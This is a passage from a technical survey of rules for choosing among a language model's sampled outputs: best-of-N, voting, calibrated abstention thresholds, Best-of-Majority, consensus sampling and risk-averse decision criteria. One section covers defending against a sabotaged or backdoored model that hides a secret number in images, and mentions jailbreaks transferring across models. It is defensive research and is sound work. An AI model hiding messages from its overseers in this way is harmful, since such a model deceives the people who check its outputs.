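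For small pools, accepting wrong answers lowers the success rate by at most N times the average φ, compared with a checker that never accepts one. With φ at 0.1% and ten candidates, that limit is one percentage point. Iyengar also proposes fitting the formula to a small labelled pilot and using it to choose N, the models and the strictness of the checker. The settings chosen this way came within 0.8 points of the best ones in hindsight, while every fixed rule of thumb fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one case. But the method counts abstentions and wrong answers equally as failures, so its recommendations don't suit a system in which a wrong answer is much worse than an abstention.

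### What a calibrated threshold promises

Two statistical methods, both by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, use labelled examples to set a cut-off with a guarantee. Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below a target α. Chen and Li used it to limit how often a system submits a wrong answer. They generated one output per problem and measured uncertainty as the average surprise of the most surprising tenth of the tokens in the part that gives the answer.

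With 300 labelled problems and a target of 6.5%, the method ranks the wrong answers from most to least confident and sets the cut-off at the 19th, so 18 of them pass. It assumes exchangeability, meaning a new problem is equally likely to be in any position among the 301. A new wrong answer passes only if it is among the 19 most confident wrong answers across all 301 problems, which has a probability of at most 19/301, or 6.3%. The argument also holds for the winner of N candidates, provided every problem goes through the same procedure.

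The 6.3% is an average over possible calibration sets, new problems and the randomness of sampling. A single cut-off can do worse, and the measured rate was above the target in 8 of Chen and Li's 36 tests. The rate is also a share of all problems, including those the system declines. On Omni-MATH, a harder set, their 8-billion-parameter model submitted wrong answers on 5.8% of problems and right ones on 16.7%. The model met the target, but about 26% of the answers a user would have seen were wrong.

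Learn-then-test can limit the selective risk itself. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of calibration examples, the chosen cut-off has a selective risk of at most α. Certifying a single cut-off at 10% risk with 90% confidence requires at least 22 accepted answers without an error, because a system with a 10% error rate would get 22 in a row right just under 10% of the time. Chen and Li calculate that choosing among ten cut-offs raises this to 44, since each cut-off could pass by luck.

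Testing the cut-offs in a fixed order avoids this penalty. Kotte starts with the strictest cut-off, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure. Kotte calls the procedure conformal risk control, but its guarantee has the learn-then-test form. On prompts like the running example, such a scan would reach D first and certify no cut-off. *I-CALM* (2026) describes a version that uses several starting points and divides δ among them. A second start at 0.65 could then succeed.

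Skipping the tests and taking the loosest cut-off that looks good enough on the calibration data does not guarantee that selective risk stays within the target. The usual proof for conformal risk control requires a loss that never rises as the cut-off gets stricter, which is true of the share of all prompts answered wrongly but not of selective risk. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact case with 25 calibration points in which one published shortcut of this kind has a true error rate of 20.8%, slightly above its target of 20%.

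All these guarantees also assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Kotte ran 16 tests with a 10% target, calibrating on one dataset and deploying on another, for instance moving from TriviaQA to Google search questions. The system missed the target in 14. When Kotte adjusted the cut-off after each observed error, 14 tests still failed at every adjustment speed. The new datasets were much harder, with error rates of at least 40% if the system answered everything.

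A monitor that learned the correct answer to every prompt, including those it declined, stayed within the target in all 16 tests by abstaining whenever it couldn't certify the risk. Kotte proves that a procedure that learns only about the prompts it answers can't guarantee staying within the target under arbitrary changes, unless it never answers.

A milder change can also make a cut-off unreliable. When Chen and Li tested their 4-billion-parameter model on Omni-MATH using the cut-off they had set on DAPO, every completed answer passed. Wrong submissions reached 9.8% with the smaller token limit and 12.8% with the larger, against a target of 6.5%. Resetting the cut-offs using 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems lowered these rates to 3.7% and 5.8%. Changing the model version, sampling temperature or pool size also changes the scores, so developers should expect to recalibrate after any of these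 changes.

### How many cases a system has to decline

However good the cut-off, some targets require a lot of abstention. Let μ be the average loss if the system answers everything, α < μ the highest average loss allowed among the answers given, and M > α the largest loss a single case can have. If the system answers a share c of cases, those contribute at most αc to the average loss and the declined cases would have contributed at most M(1−c). So μ ≤ αc + M(1−c), which Kotte rearranges into a floor:

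$$\text{share declined} \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{M-\alpha}.$$

If the maximum loss per case is 1, a system must decline at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of cases to cut the average loss from 0.20 over all cases to 0.05 over those it answers. For example, if 20 of 100 answers are wrong, declining 15 of the wrong ones leaves 5 errors in 85 answers, which is slightly above 5%. Declining 16 leaves 4 errors in 84, which meets the target.

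A system reaches this floor only if its confidence score picks out the worst cases perfectly and enough cases have the maximum loss. Otherwise, the average loss of the declined cases replaces M. If only half of the declined cases are wrong, the system must decline 0.15/0.45, or a third, of all cases. If it declines at random, the declined cases have the same average loss as the others, so it can meet the target only by declining every case.

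For a 10% target, Kotte calculates minimum abstention rates of 15.6% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on finding names in news text and 78% for smaller models on Google search questions. These minimums apply to a fixed set of answers, so a better selection rule can lower them. For example, if voting reduced the average loss before abstention from 0.20 to 0.15, meeting a target of 0.05 would require declining at least 10.5% of cases instead of 15.8%.

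### The correct answers that abstention withholds

*When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) measures how many correct answers a system loses by abstaining. The model first lists the information it needs to answer a question, then rates its support for each item from 0 to 1. It answers only if the average rating is at least 0.90. This takes three calls to the model instead of one. Şenol tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

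In the main variant, the models answered 87.6% of questions. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of all questions, and they fell for every model. But 68.7% of the abstentions were on questions that the ordinary prompt got right. Selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, fell from 13.1% to 10.3%. The models declined 12.3% of questions to reach that rate, when declining about 3% would have been enough if the ordinary prompt had got all of those wrong.

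Right answers fell by about 8.2 percentage points and wrong ones by 4.2, so the method is worthwhile only if an error does about twice as much harm as a right answer does good, before counting the extra calls. Abstaining gives up few right answers when the model would often have been wrong. On 300 open-ended factual questions, where five models were wrong 41.2% of the time, wrong answers fell by 13.8 points and right ones by only about 3. Abstention was therefore worthwhile there even if an error did only a quarter as much harm as a right answer did good.

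Eight of the eleven models, from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5, scored between 89.0% and 89.2% on TruthfulQA when asked directly. Such close scores suggest that the benchmark barely distinguishes these models, perhaps because they miss the same questions or because some answers in the key are wrong.

The statistical guarantee can reduce the number of questions a model answers. Wang and colleagues set a target of 20% selective risk and compared their certified cut-offs with the uncertified shortcut. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, Qwen2.5-32B answered practically every question under the shortcut, with 16.0% errors, already within the target. Under their main certified design, it answered 77.5%, with 7.8% errors. Nearly all of that reduction came from a cautious starting point. When they started from the loosest cut-off they could certify, the model again answered practically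 every question, with 16.0% errors. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 34.7% of questions under the shortcut but only 0.4% under the main certified design. Learn-then-test answered more questions than that design in 51 of 60 settings, so part of the reduction comes from Wang and colleagues' particular certificate. But in Chen and Li's tests on Omni-MATH, learn-then-test certified only 3 of 72 configurations, all at a loose target of 30%.

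Zhang and colleagues compared three methods of training a model to abstain with a simpler method, in which they trained the model only to answer correctly and then applied a cut-off from a separate confidence estimator. At equal answer rates, the simpler method had lower selective risk on average than the other three, by 1.5, 8.1 and 9.4 percentage points. The strongest of the three abstention-trained models, TruthRL, was no better at picking which answers to withhold than a semantic-entropy cut-off on the original model. Its advantage over that cut-off came from answering more questions correctly. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining also hardly changed its answer rate, whereas a separate cut-off can be changed at any time.

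Chen and Li reached much the same conclusion on mathematics. On DAPO, their model trained on correctness alone and then calibrated gave 33.9% right and 7.1% wrong answers, compared with 29.4% and 10.2% for the penalty-trained model. On Omni-MATH with the larger token limit, however, the penalty-trained model kept 4 percentage points more right answers once it also had a calibrated cut-off. Neither approach makes a weak model reliable. When matched to TruthRL's answer rates, Zhang and colleagues' best system still got about 26% of its answers wrong.

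## Rules that combine scores with agreement

A threshold can withhold a bad answer, but it can't replace it with a better one from the same pool. A rule needs better evidence about the candidates to do that, and it can get some by using both their scores and their counts. In the running example, the scorer ranks the rare harmful answer, D, first and the common error, B, last. A count can favour B but almost never D. A rule that requires both a reasonable count and a good score can therefore avoid both answers.

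### Weighting votes by score

In 2022, Yifei Li and colleagues suggested adding up the proxy scores of all candidates with the same final answer and returning the answer with the highest total. In a large pool from the running example, with A1 and A2 merged, the correct answer's total is 0.355 per candidate drawn, compared with 0.24 for B, 0.085 for C and 0.01 for D.

The weights help only when the vote is fairly close. If B had 50% of the samples and the correct answer 39%, their totals would be about 0.30 and 0.28, so B would still win. Squaring the scores before adding them would put the correct answer ahead by 0.20 to 0.18. Steeper weights make the rule more like best-of-N, and if they are steep enough, D wins.

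Di, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove in *Best-of-Majority* that, for any fixed increasing weight function, a score-weighted vote can fail even with a perfect scorer. For example, suppose a model gives the best answer, with a true value of 1, 10% of the time and a mediocre answer, with a true value of 0.5, 40% of the time. Weighting by true value gives totals of 0.10 and 0.20, so the mediocre answer wins, and more samples make this more certain.

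The totals also depend on where the scale's zero is. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only the differences between scores, so it could just as well score every output in the running example 1 lower. Best-of-N would still return the same candidate. In a score-weighted vote, however, all the totals would be negative, each extra vote would lower an answer's total, and D would usually win when it was in the pool.

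Something like this may explain a result that Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) report in *Majority of the Bests*. They drew 128 samples per question from Qwen2.5-3B and scored them with GRM, a 3-billion-parameter reward model. On CommonsenseQA, the score-weighted vote was right 54.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% for a plain vote and 77.7% for best-of-N. On four other benchmarks, its accuracy was within about 1.3 points of the plain vote's.

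### Best-of-Majority

Di and colleagues instead use the count only to exclude rare answers. Their rule, Best-of-Majority, discards every answer whose share of the N samples is below a threshold α and returns the highest-scoring answers among the rest. Being more common gives the remaining answers no further advantage, so B could have 80% of the samples and still rank below any remaining answer with a higher score.

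They study a setting in which the system may submit up to k answers and only the best of them counts. (With k = 1, this is the ordinary problem of returning one answer.) They assume a single best answer with a true value of 1. Let p* be the model's probability of giving that answer, ε_opt the scorer's error on it, and ε² the scorer's average squared error on ordinary samples. With α set to three-quarters of p*, the regret satisfies, up to constant factors,

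$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + \sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{k\,p^*}} + \frac{1}{p^*}\,e^{-Np^*/32}.$$

The middle term comes from a short argument about where large errors can hide. An answer with probability q contributes q times its squared error to the average, so its error can't exceed ε/√q. At 1% probability, the limit is 10ε, while at 7.5% it is less than 4ε. By discarding rare answers, the rule discards the ones that could be most overrated. (The χ² penalty in InferenceTimePessimism is based on a similar idea.)

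The last term accounts for the risk that the observed shares are misleading, and it shrinks to zero as N grows. With p* = 0.10 and the constant set to 1, this term falls below 0.001 at about 3,000 samples. The middle term is then about 0.03 for ε = 0.01 and k = 1, and half that for k = 4. Di and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee a better dependence on these quantities when p* is at most 1/(2k).

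They also construct cases where the older rules fail:

- **Majority vote** fails when more than k bad answers are each more common than the best one. The regret then stays above a constant, however many samples the system draws and however good the scorer is.
- **Best-of-N** fails when N is too small to include the best answer, or when the pool is large enough to include several rare answers that the scorer overrates. In the second case, the regret can grow as √(Nε²/k) until it reaches a constant.

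Scoring a system by the best of its k submissions makes sense if a proof checker or an expert will examine all of them, but it is a poor measure of safety when a user might act on any of them. In the running example, a system that submitted both C and D would get full marks.

Di and colleagues tested the rules with Qwen3-4B and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems solved when the system could submit one, three or ten answers.

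| Rule | 1 answer | 3 answers | 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 83.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote | 86.4 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.3% | 86.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 0.5% | 86.8 | 89.6 | 90.2 |
| Best-of-Majority, α = 1.5% | 87.4 | 89.4 | 89.8 |

The main MATH-500 runs used 500 samples per problem, so a threshold of 0.3% removes only answers that appear once. Removing these alone raised best-of-N's accuracy by 2.4 points for a single answer, which suggests that many of its errors were one-off answers with inflated scores. Best-of-Majority's advantage over a plain vote is small, at most 1 point (five problems), and the lowest threshold did slightly worse than the vote. On problems from the AIME competition, best-of-N tended to get worse between 100 and 2,000 samples, whereas Best-of-Majority stayed fairly stable and did better than both best-of-N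 and the plain vote from 200 samples onwards.

### When the harmful answer isn't rare

In a large pool from the running example, a 5% threshold keeps A1, A2, B and C and removes D. C has the highest remaining score, so the rule returns C, which is worth +2, the best possible result. Neither a vote nor best-of-N returns C with a large pool. If the model instead gave D 6% of the time and B 35%, with everything else unchanged, D would pass the threshold and the rule would return D because it has the highest score.

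| N | Samples needed to pass | Chance of returning D if D has 1% | Mean true value if D has 1% | Chance of returning D if D has 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 18% | −0.3 | 71% |
| 40 | 2 | 6% | 1.2 | 70% |
| 100 | 5 | 0.3% | 1.9 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.0% | 2.0 | 92% |

With 20 samples or fewer, an answer passes if it appears once, so the rule is the same as best-of-N. At N = 100 with D at 1%, the CVaR over the worst 5% of cases is about +0.7, compared with −2.8 for a single random sample. With D at 6%, the worst 5% of cases are all D, so the CVaR is −10.

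The rule assumes that answers the scorer badly overrates are rarer than the good answer. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a more common D also raises the scorer's average error. If the true values are rescaled so that D is 0 and C is 1, D's score of 0.95 is too high by 0.95. With D at 6%, this one mistake makes ε² at least 0.054. The middle term of the bound is then about 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the guarantee still holds but is very weak.

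A threshold of 8% would remove D and keep C, while 11% would remove both, so a developer would have to know their probabilities to choose 8%. Choosing α from p*, as the theorem does, requires knowing how often the model gives the best answer, which varies between prompts.

### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N is random, since a different pool of outputs can produce a different winner. Rakhsha and colleagues found that the correct answer is often the most likely result of best-of-N but is not reliably selected. On one mathematics question, Qwen2.5-3B was right 30% of the time with a single sample and at most 80% of the time with best-of-N, even for large N. On about 175 of 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had a success rate between 10% and 90%.

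Majority of the Bests estimates which answer best-of-N would return most often. It draws m candidates from the existing pool, allowing repeats, and records the answer with the highest score. After repeating this thousands of times, it returns the answer it recorded most often. This resampling, known in statistics as bootstrapping, takes hardly any computation because the language model doesn't generate anything new.

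The resamples must be much smaller than the pool. If m = N, the candidate with the highest score appears in about 63% of the resamples and wins every time it appears, so the rule returns the best-of-N winner. Rakhsha and colleagues set m to the square root of N, or choose it automatically by looking for a value where small changes barely affect the distribution of winners. Both methods came close to the best accuracy they found by trying many values of m.

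In the running example, with a very large pool and A1 and A2 merged, Majority of the Bests returns the ordinary correct answer for m up to 6, C for m from 7 to 68, and D for m of 69 or more. The rule therefore works like a soft frequency threshold. The highest-scoring answer wins more than half the resamples once its share of the pool exceeds roughly 0.69/m, so a larger m lets rarer answers win. With m = 10 and D at 6% of the pool, D wins 46% of the resamples and C wins 36%, so this rule also returns D.

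The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B with GRM and 128 samples. The standard errors are about 1 point.

| Rule | MATH-500 | MMLU-Pro maths | MMLU-Pro chemistry | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 64.0 | 66.1 | 49.0 | 81.0 | 77.7 |
| Majority vote | 66.4 | 65.6 | 52.5 | 80.4 | 76.2 |
| Score-weighted vote | 67.5 | 64.4 | 53.1 | 81.3 | 54.9 |
| Majority of the Bests | 70.0 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 82.9 | 77.4 |

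Majority of the Bests improved on best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of three generators (3 to 9 billion parameters), two reward models and five benchmarks. It helped most when the generator and reward model were good enough to make the correct answer the most likely winner but not a near-certain one.

Voting among the winners of resamples can also do worse than best-of-N. If best-of-N would return a particular wrong answer 45% of the time and the right one 40%, the vote reduces the chance of success from 40% to almost zero. When the scorer is accurate but the generator is rarely right, small resamples often miss the few correct candidates that best-of-N would have found.

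### Adding a similarity term

For open-ended text, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, replace the count with MBR's average similarity. Their rule, MBR-BoN, returns the candidate with the highest

$$\hat r(y) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}u(y,y_j),$$

where r̂ is the proxy score and u the similarity between two texts. With β = 0 this is best-of-N, and as β grows it approaches MBR.

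With the original similarity scores from the running example and a large pool, the rule returns D for β below about 0.30, C for β between 0.30 and 0.51, and A2 above that. The range for C is narrow, and it disappears if D resembles the other outputs. If D's similarity to every other output is 0.7, D has the highest proxy score and average similarity, so the rule returns it at every β.

A KL penalty is a more familiar way to keep outputs close to the base model, but it works badly on single texts because it treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as entirely different outputs. A similarity function treats them as nearly the same. Jinnai and colleagues tried a KL penalty and found that it didn't improve on best-of-N in most cases.

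Tests of MBR-BoN used requests for helpful or harmless replies, with up to 128 samples from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and from the smaller Dolly model. Three weak reward models served as proxies, and a stronger one, Eurus, stood in for true quality. The proxies' rank correlations with Eurus were only 0.32 to 0.40. MBR-BoN got higher Eurus scores than both best-of-N and MBR in most settings.

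The best β depends heavily on the task and the reward model's scale. The chosen values ranged from 0.05 to 20. For one proxy, the choice was always 20, the largest value tested, so an even greater weight on similarity might have done better. Tuning used up to 1,000 prompts per dataset, although about ten were enough to beat best-of-N. Both the tuning and the main evaluation relied on Eurus's scores, and no people rated the outputs. The experiments are good evidence that similarity can compensate for a weak scorer, but they don't show how often the rule returns a seriously harmful reply.

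### Agreement between different models

When a single model gives D 6% of the time, its samples can't reveal that D is harmful. Other models' samples might, if they rarely or never include D. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses this idea to protect against a faulty or sabotaged model, particularly when nobody can detect the harm in the output itself, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image.

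Consensus sampling uses k models, of which it assumes that at least s are safe, without knowing which. In each round it picks a model at random, draws an output y, and asks every model for its probability of producing y. It accepts y with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

With three models and s = 2, an output with probabilities of 0.10, 0.08 and 0.09 has an acceptance probability of 0.085/0.09, or 0.94. If the probabilities are 0.20, 0.001 and 0.001, the acceptance probability is 0.001/0.067, or 0.015. One model can therefore do little to promote an output that the others would rarely produce. If the system accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

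The chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In each round, the chance of drawing an output y and accepting it is the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to y. This can't exceed the average over any s models, including the s safest. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that the risk of one round is at most the average risk of the s safest models, and R rounds multiply this bound by at most R. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", so nobody has to choose one in advance.

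The abstention probability is (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the s smallest probabilities. The overlap between two models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, then Z is at least 0.1 and the abstention probability is at most 0.9^R, which is 35% for R = 10 and just under 10% for R = 22. If the safe models have an average risk of one in a million, the risk at R = 22 is at most 22 in a million.

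Suppose one of three models in the running example is sabotaged so that it always returns D, while the other two keep the original probabilities. Picking a model at random would return D 34% of the time. With R = 5, consensus sampling returns D 1.9% of the time and abstains 3% of the time. But it returns B 38% of the time, because B is common in both sound models and the method does not assess quality.

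Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from Janus-Pro-7B, an open model. Two sources generated images normally, and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image. Across 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the unsafe rate extends to 12%. The two normal sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, whereas separately trained models would not.

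Low overlap is the method's main limitation. Suppose two models write texts by making a series of independent stylistic choices, and one model picks the first option 60% of the time while the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 after one choice but only about 0.04 after a hundred. With three models and s = 2, guaranteeing abstention below 10% then takes about 114 rounds, and the risk bound is 114 times the safe models' average risk. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long texts. They expect the method to be more practical for yes-or-no decisions and other short answers, and suggest steering several models towards one standard way of answering.

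*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) removes abstention by choosing among the rejected candidates when all rounds fail. The paper reports that in a simulation, safe models supplied 83% of this method's outputs, compared with 20% for consensus sampling. That comparison counts abstentions as failures. Of the answers consensus sampling did give, about 72% came from safe models.

### How independent different models are

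Using several models helps only if they don't share faults. A backdoor planted in one model is unlikely to exist in the others, so consensus sampling should work well against it. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training, because some work on many models.

Models also tend to share ordinary mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, but agreement on wrong answers weakens a vote whatever its cause.

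Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on their errors. More accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and, where known, architecture and size. The errors of a panel built from several companies' best models may therefore be less independent than a developer would expect from the different names. A Google model and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

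Correlation limits the value of extra models just as it limits the value of repeated attempts at one problem. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that when voters tend to be right or wrong together, adding more of them doesn't guarantee a more reliable majority. The nine judges mentioned earlier, worth about 2.2 independent votes, came from seven model families (*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, 2026), so mixing families didn't prevent the problem. If every pair of judges were equally correlated, that figure would imply a correlation of about 0.39, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

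*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the resulting error rate for questions with two possible answers. In its model, an error depends partly on a factor that all models share, such as a misleading question, and partly on factors specific to each one. If every model has an error rate e below one half, the error rate of a majority vote approaches

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

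as the number of models grows, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err. For e = 20% and ρ = 0.5, the limit is about 12%. A vote would remove less than half of the errors, however many models took part.

A large panel can even do worse than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports 84.3% accuracy for a vote among 15 models and 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors and concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the answers can recover the correct ones. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiment tested only an equal vote, which gives the weakest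 models as much influence as the strongest.

Shared errors are also a problem when one model generates the candidates and another scores them. Kim and colleagues used some models' answers as the key for grading others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as right when it had made the same mistake. In the running example, Best-of-Majority avoids B only because the scorer ranks B last. If the scorer shared the misconception and gave B a score of 0.90, B would pass the 5% threshold and win. A developer can check for this by collecting the generator's most frequent wrong answers on labelled prompts and comparing their scores with those of the correct answers.

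## How the cost of an error decides between the rules

The running example now has a result for each kind of rule. In the table's last column, the harmful output D is worth −v instead of −10, so a larger v means more serious harm.

| Rule | Mean true value if D is worth −10 | Mean true value if D is worth −v |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.19 | 0.29 − 0.01v |
| Best-of-4 | 0.85 | 1.243 − 0.0394v |
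| Best-of-10 | 0.54 | 1.497 − 0.0956v |
| Best-of-100 | −5.61 | 0.732 − 0.634v |
| Vote on exact wordings | −1 | −1 |
| MBR | +1 | +1 |
| Answer only if half the samples agree | 0 | 0 |
| Drop answers below 5%, then take the top score | +2 | +2 |

The last four rows are limits for very large pools. A vote that counts A1 and A2 as one answer also reaches +1.

Leaving D aside, best-of-10 gains 0.254 more per prompt than best-of-4, but its chance of returning D is 0.0562 higher, so it is better when v is below 0.254/0.0562, or about 4.5. MBR's certain +1 beats best-of-4 when v is above about 6.2, and beats best-of-N at every pool size when v is above about 6.6. When v is above about 43, even returning nothing is better than best-of-N at every pool size.

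The choice of −10 for D was arbitrary, and it put the example in a range where MBR beats best-of-N. With a harm of 3, best-of-10 would average 1.21 and MBR would still average 1.

The frequency filter in the last row looks best however bad D is, only because its pool is unlimited and D is rare. With 100 samples, it returns D on about 0.3% of runs and averages roughly 1.97 − 0.0034v. MBR with 100 samples averages about 0.86, so it does better than the filter once v exceeds about 320.

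A developer may also be unsure how rare D is. Suppose there is a probability q that the model gives D 6% of the time, in which case the filter returns D. (A merged vote would still return the ordinary correct answer.) The filter is then worth 2(1−q) − qv, which is more than the vote's +1 only if

$$q < \frac{1}{v+2}.$$

At v = 10, the developer can accept an 8% chance of being wrong about D's rarity. At v = 1,000, the limit is 0.1%, and few developers could justify that much confidence about an output they have probably never seen.

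### Severe harm and risk aversion

None of these comparisons involves risk aversion, which means giving up some expected value to avoid a bad outcome. At v = 10, even someone who doesn't mind risk should prefer MBR to best-of-4, because MBR has the higher average. At v = 5, best-of-4 averages 1.046 and MBR always gives +1, so someone who chooses MBR is being risk-averse, giving up 0.046 per answer to avoid a 3.9% chance of D.

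*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a gamble with a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, yet many people would choose the certain rescue. They can't justify this by saying that the third life matters less than the first, since every life counts equally. Thoma calls this preference pure risk aversion and finds it neither irrational nor immoral. She points out that artificial agents are usually designed to maximise the expected value of an objective, which rules out this kind of risk aversion.

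The two reasons for caution call for different changes. A developer who thinks best-of-4 is too dangerous at v = 5 should first check whether 5 is too low, since it may leave out lawsuits, lost trust or harm to third parties. If the figure is right and the developer still prefers MBR, they need to change the objective.

### Three ways to give bad outcomes more weight

**Expected utility** averages the utilities of the outcomes instead of their values, and the agent picks the option with the highest average. If D has a value of −5 but a utility of −7, and the other utilities equal the values, best-of-4 has an expected utility of 0.97, below MBR's 1, so the agent picks MBR. Losses count for more than gains of the same size, so the utility curve is concave.

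The main objection to expected utility is that no utility scale can represent some reasonable-looking preferences. In the best-known example, from Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain OK prize to a gamble with a 10% chance of a good prize, an 89% chance of the OK one and a 1% chance of a bad one. The same people prefer a 10% chance of the good prize to an 11% chance of the OK one, with the bad prize otherwise in both gambles. If the bad prize has utility 0, the first preference requires 0.11·u(OK) to be greater than 0.10·u(good), and the second requires the reverse. Buchak (2012), in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, attributes this conflict to the fact that expected utility does not account for features of a gamble as a whole, such as its worst outcome.

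Defenders of expected utility can reply that the preferences are mistaken or that the outcomes need a fuller description, according to a review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On the second reply, getting the bad prize may be worse for someone who turned down a certain OK one than for someone who had no certain option, because the first person regrets the choice. This is plausible for people who feel regret, but it is hard to see what regret would add to the harm a wrong drug dose does to a patient.

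**CVaR** can be an objective as well as a measurement. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to optimise it directly, often by linear programming, and noted that the method also works outside finance. For best-of-4 at v = 5, the average over the worst 5% of cases is −4.15, compared with +1 for MBR.

CVaR ignores everything outside the tail. If D did no more harm than the common error B, best-of-4 would be right on 93.5% of runs and average 1.20. Its CVaR would still be −1, so a developer who looked only at CVaR would switch the system off to get 0 instead. The natural remedy is to use CVaR as a limit and choose the rule with the highest mean among those whose CVaR is acceptable. This still requires someone to choose the limit and the size of the tail, here 5%.

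**Risk-weighted expected utility** gives some weight to every outcome but more to the worse ones. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, starts with the worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least, and then adds each possible improvement. Expected utility multiplies an improvement by the probability of getting it. Buchak multiplies it by a function r of that probability. With outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and utility equal to value,

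$$\text{REU} = x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,(x_i - x_{i-1}).$$

If r(p) = p, this is the ordinary average. A risk-averse agent has a convex r such as p², which gives less weight to improvements that are far from certain. In Buchak's example, a job at a start-up has an expected utility of 4.01 and a dull but stable job has 4. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value drops to 3.10 and the stable job's stays at 4.

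For best-of-4 at v = 5, the outcomes are −5, −1, +1 and +2, and the calculation is

$$-5 + 4(0.961)^2 + 2(0.935)^2 + 1(0.333)^2 \approx 0.55.$$

This agent clearly prefers MBR's certain +1. Squaring the probabilities gives the average of the worse of two independent runs, which helps picture how cautious the agent is. CVaR fits the same formula. For the worst 5% of cases, r(p) is 0 up to p = 0.95 and then rises linearly to 1.

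Critics charge that such an agent can end up with a sure loss. If it decides each case afresh, it may turn down a long series of gambles one by one even though it would accept the series as a whole. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, gives an example in which the agent would pay about $4,000 to force itself to accept them all, when it could have accepted them for free. The usual reply is that a rational agent can make a plan at the start and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. People may find this hard, but a selection rule in software does it automatically. Thoma objects that an agent that plans for its whole series of decisions will behave almost as if it were risk-neutral.

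### Does repetition justify following the average?

A system that answers thousands of prompts is in this position. Its developer could argue that good and bad results will even out, so only the average matters.

The economist Paul Samuelson (1963), in *Risk and Uncertainty*, thought arguments of this kind contain a fallacy. He had offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred tosses, because he would then be virtually sure to come out ahead. The colleague was right about the odds, since he needed to win only 34 of the 100 tosses, and the chance of winning fewer is about 1 in 2,300.

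Samuelson proved that the two answers are inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could lead to. After 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the last one, whatever has happened so far, so 100 tosses are worse than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to none. The colleague had considered only that a loss of $10,000 is very unlikely, and not that it is much worse than a loss of $100.

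Samuelson also considered the principle of choosing whichever option will more probably turn out better. He rejected it because it can favour X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Neither this principle nor a win-rate accounts for the size of a loss. Best-of-4 does better than MBR on 33% of runs, by returning C, and worse on only 6.5%, so it has the higher win-rate however much harm D does.

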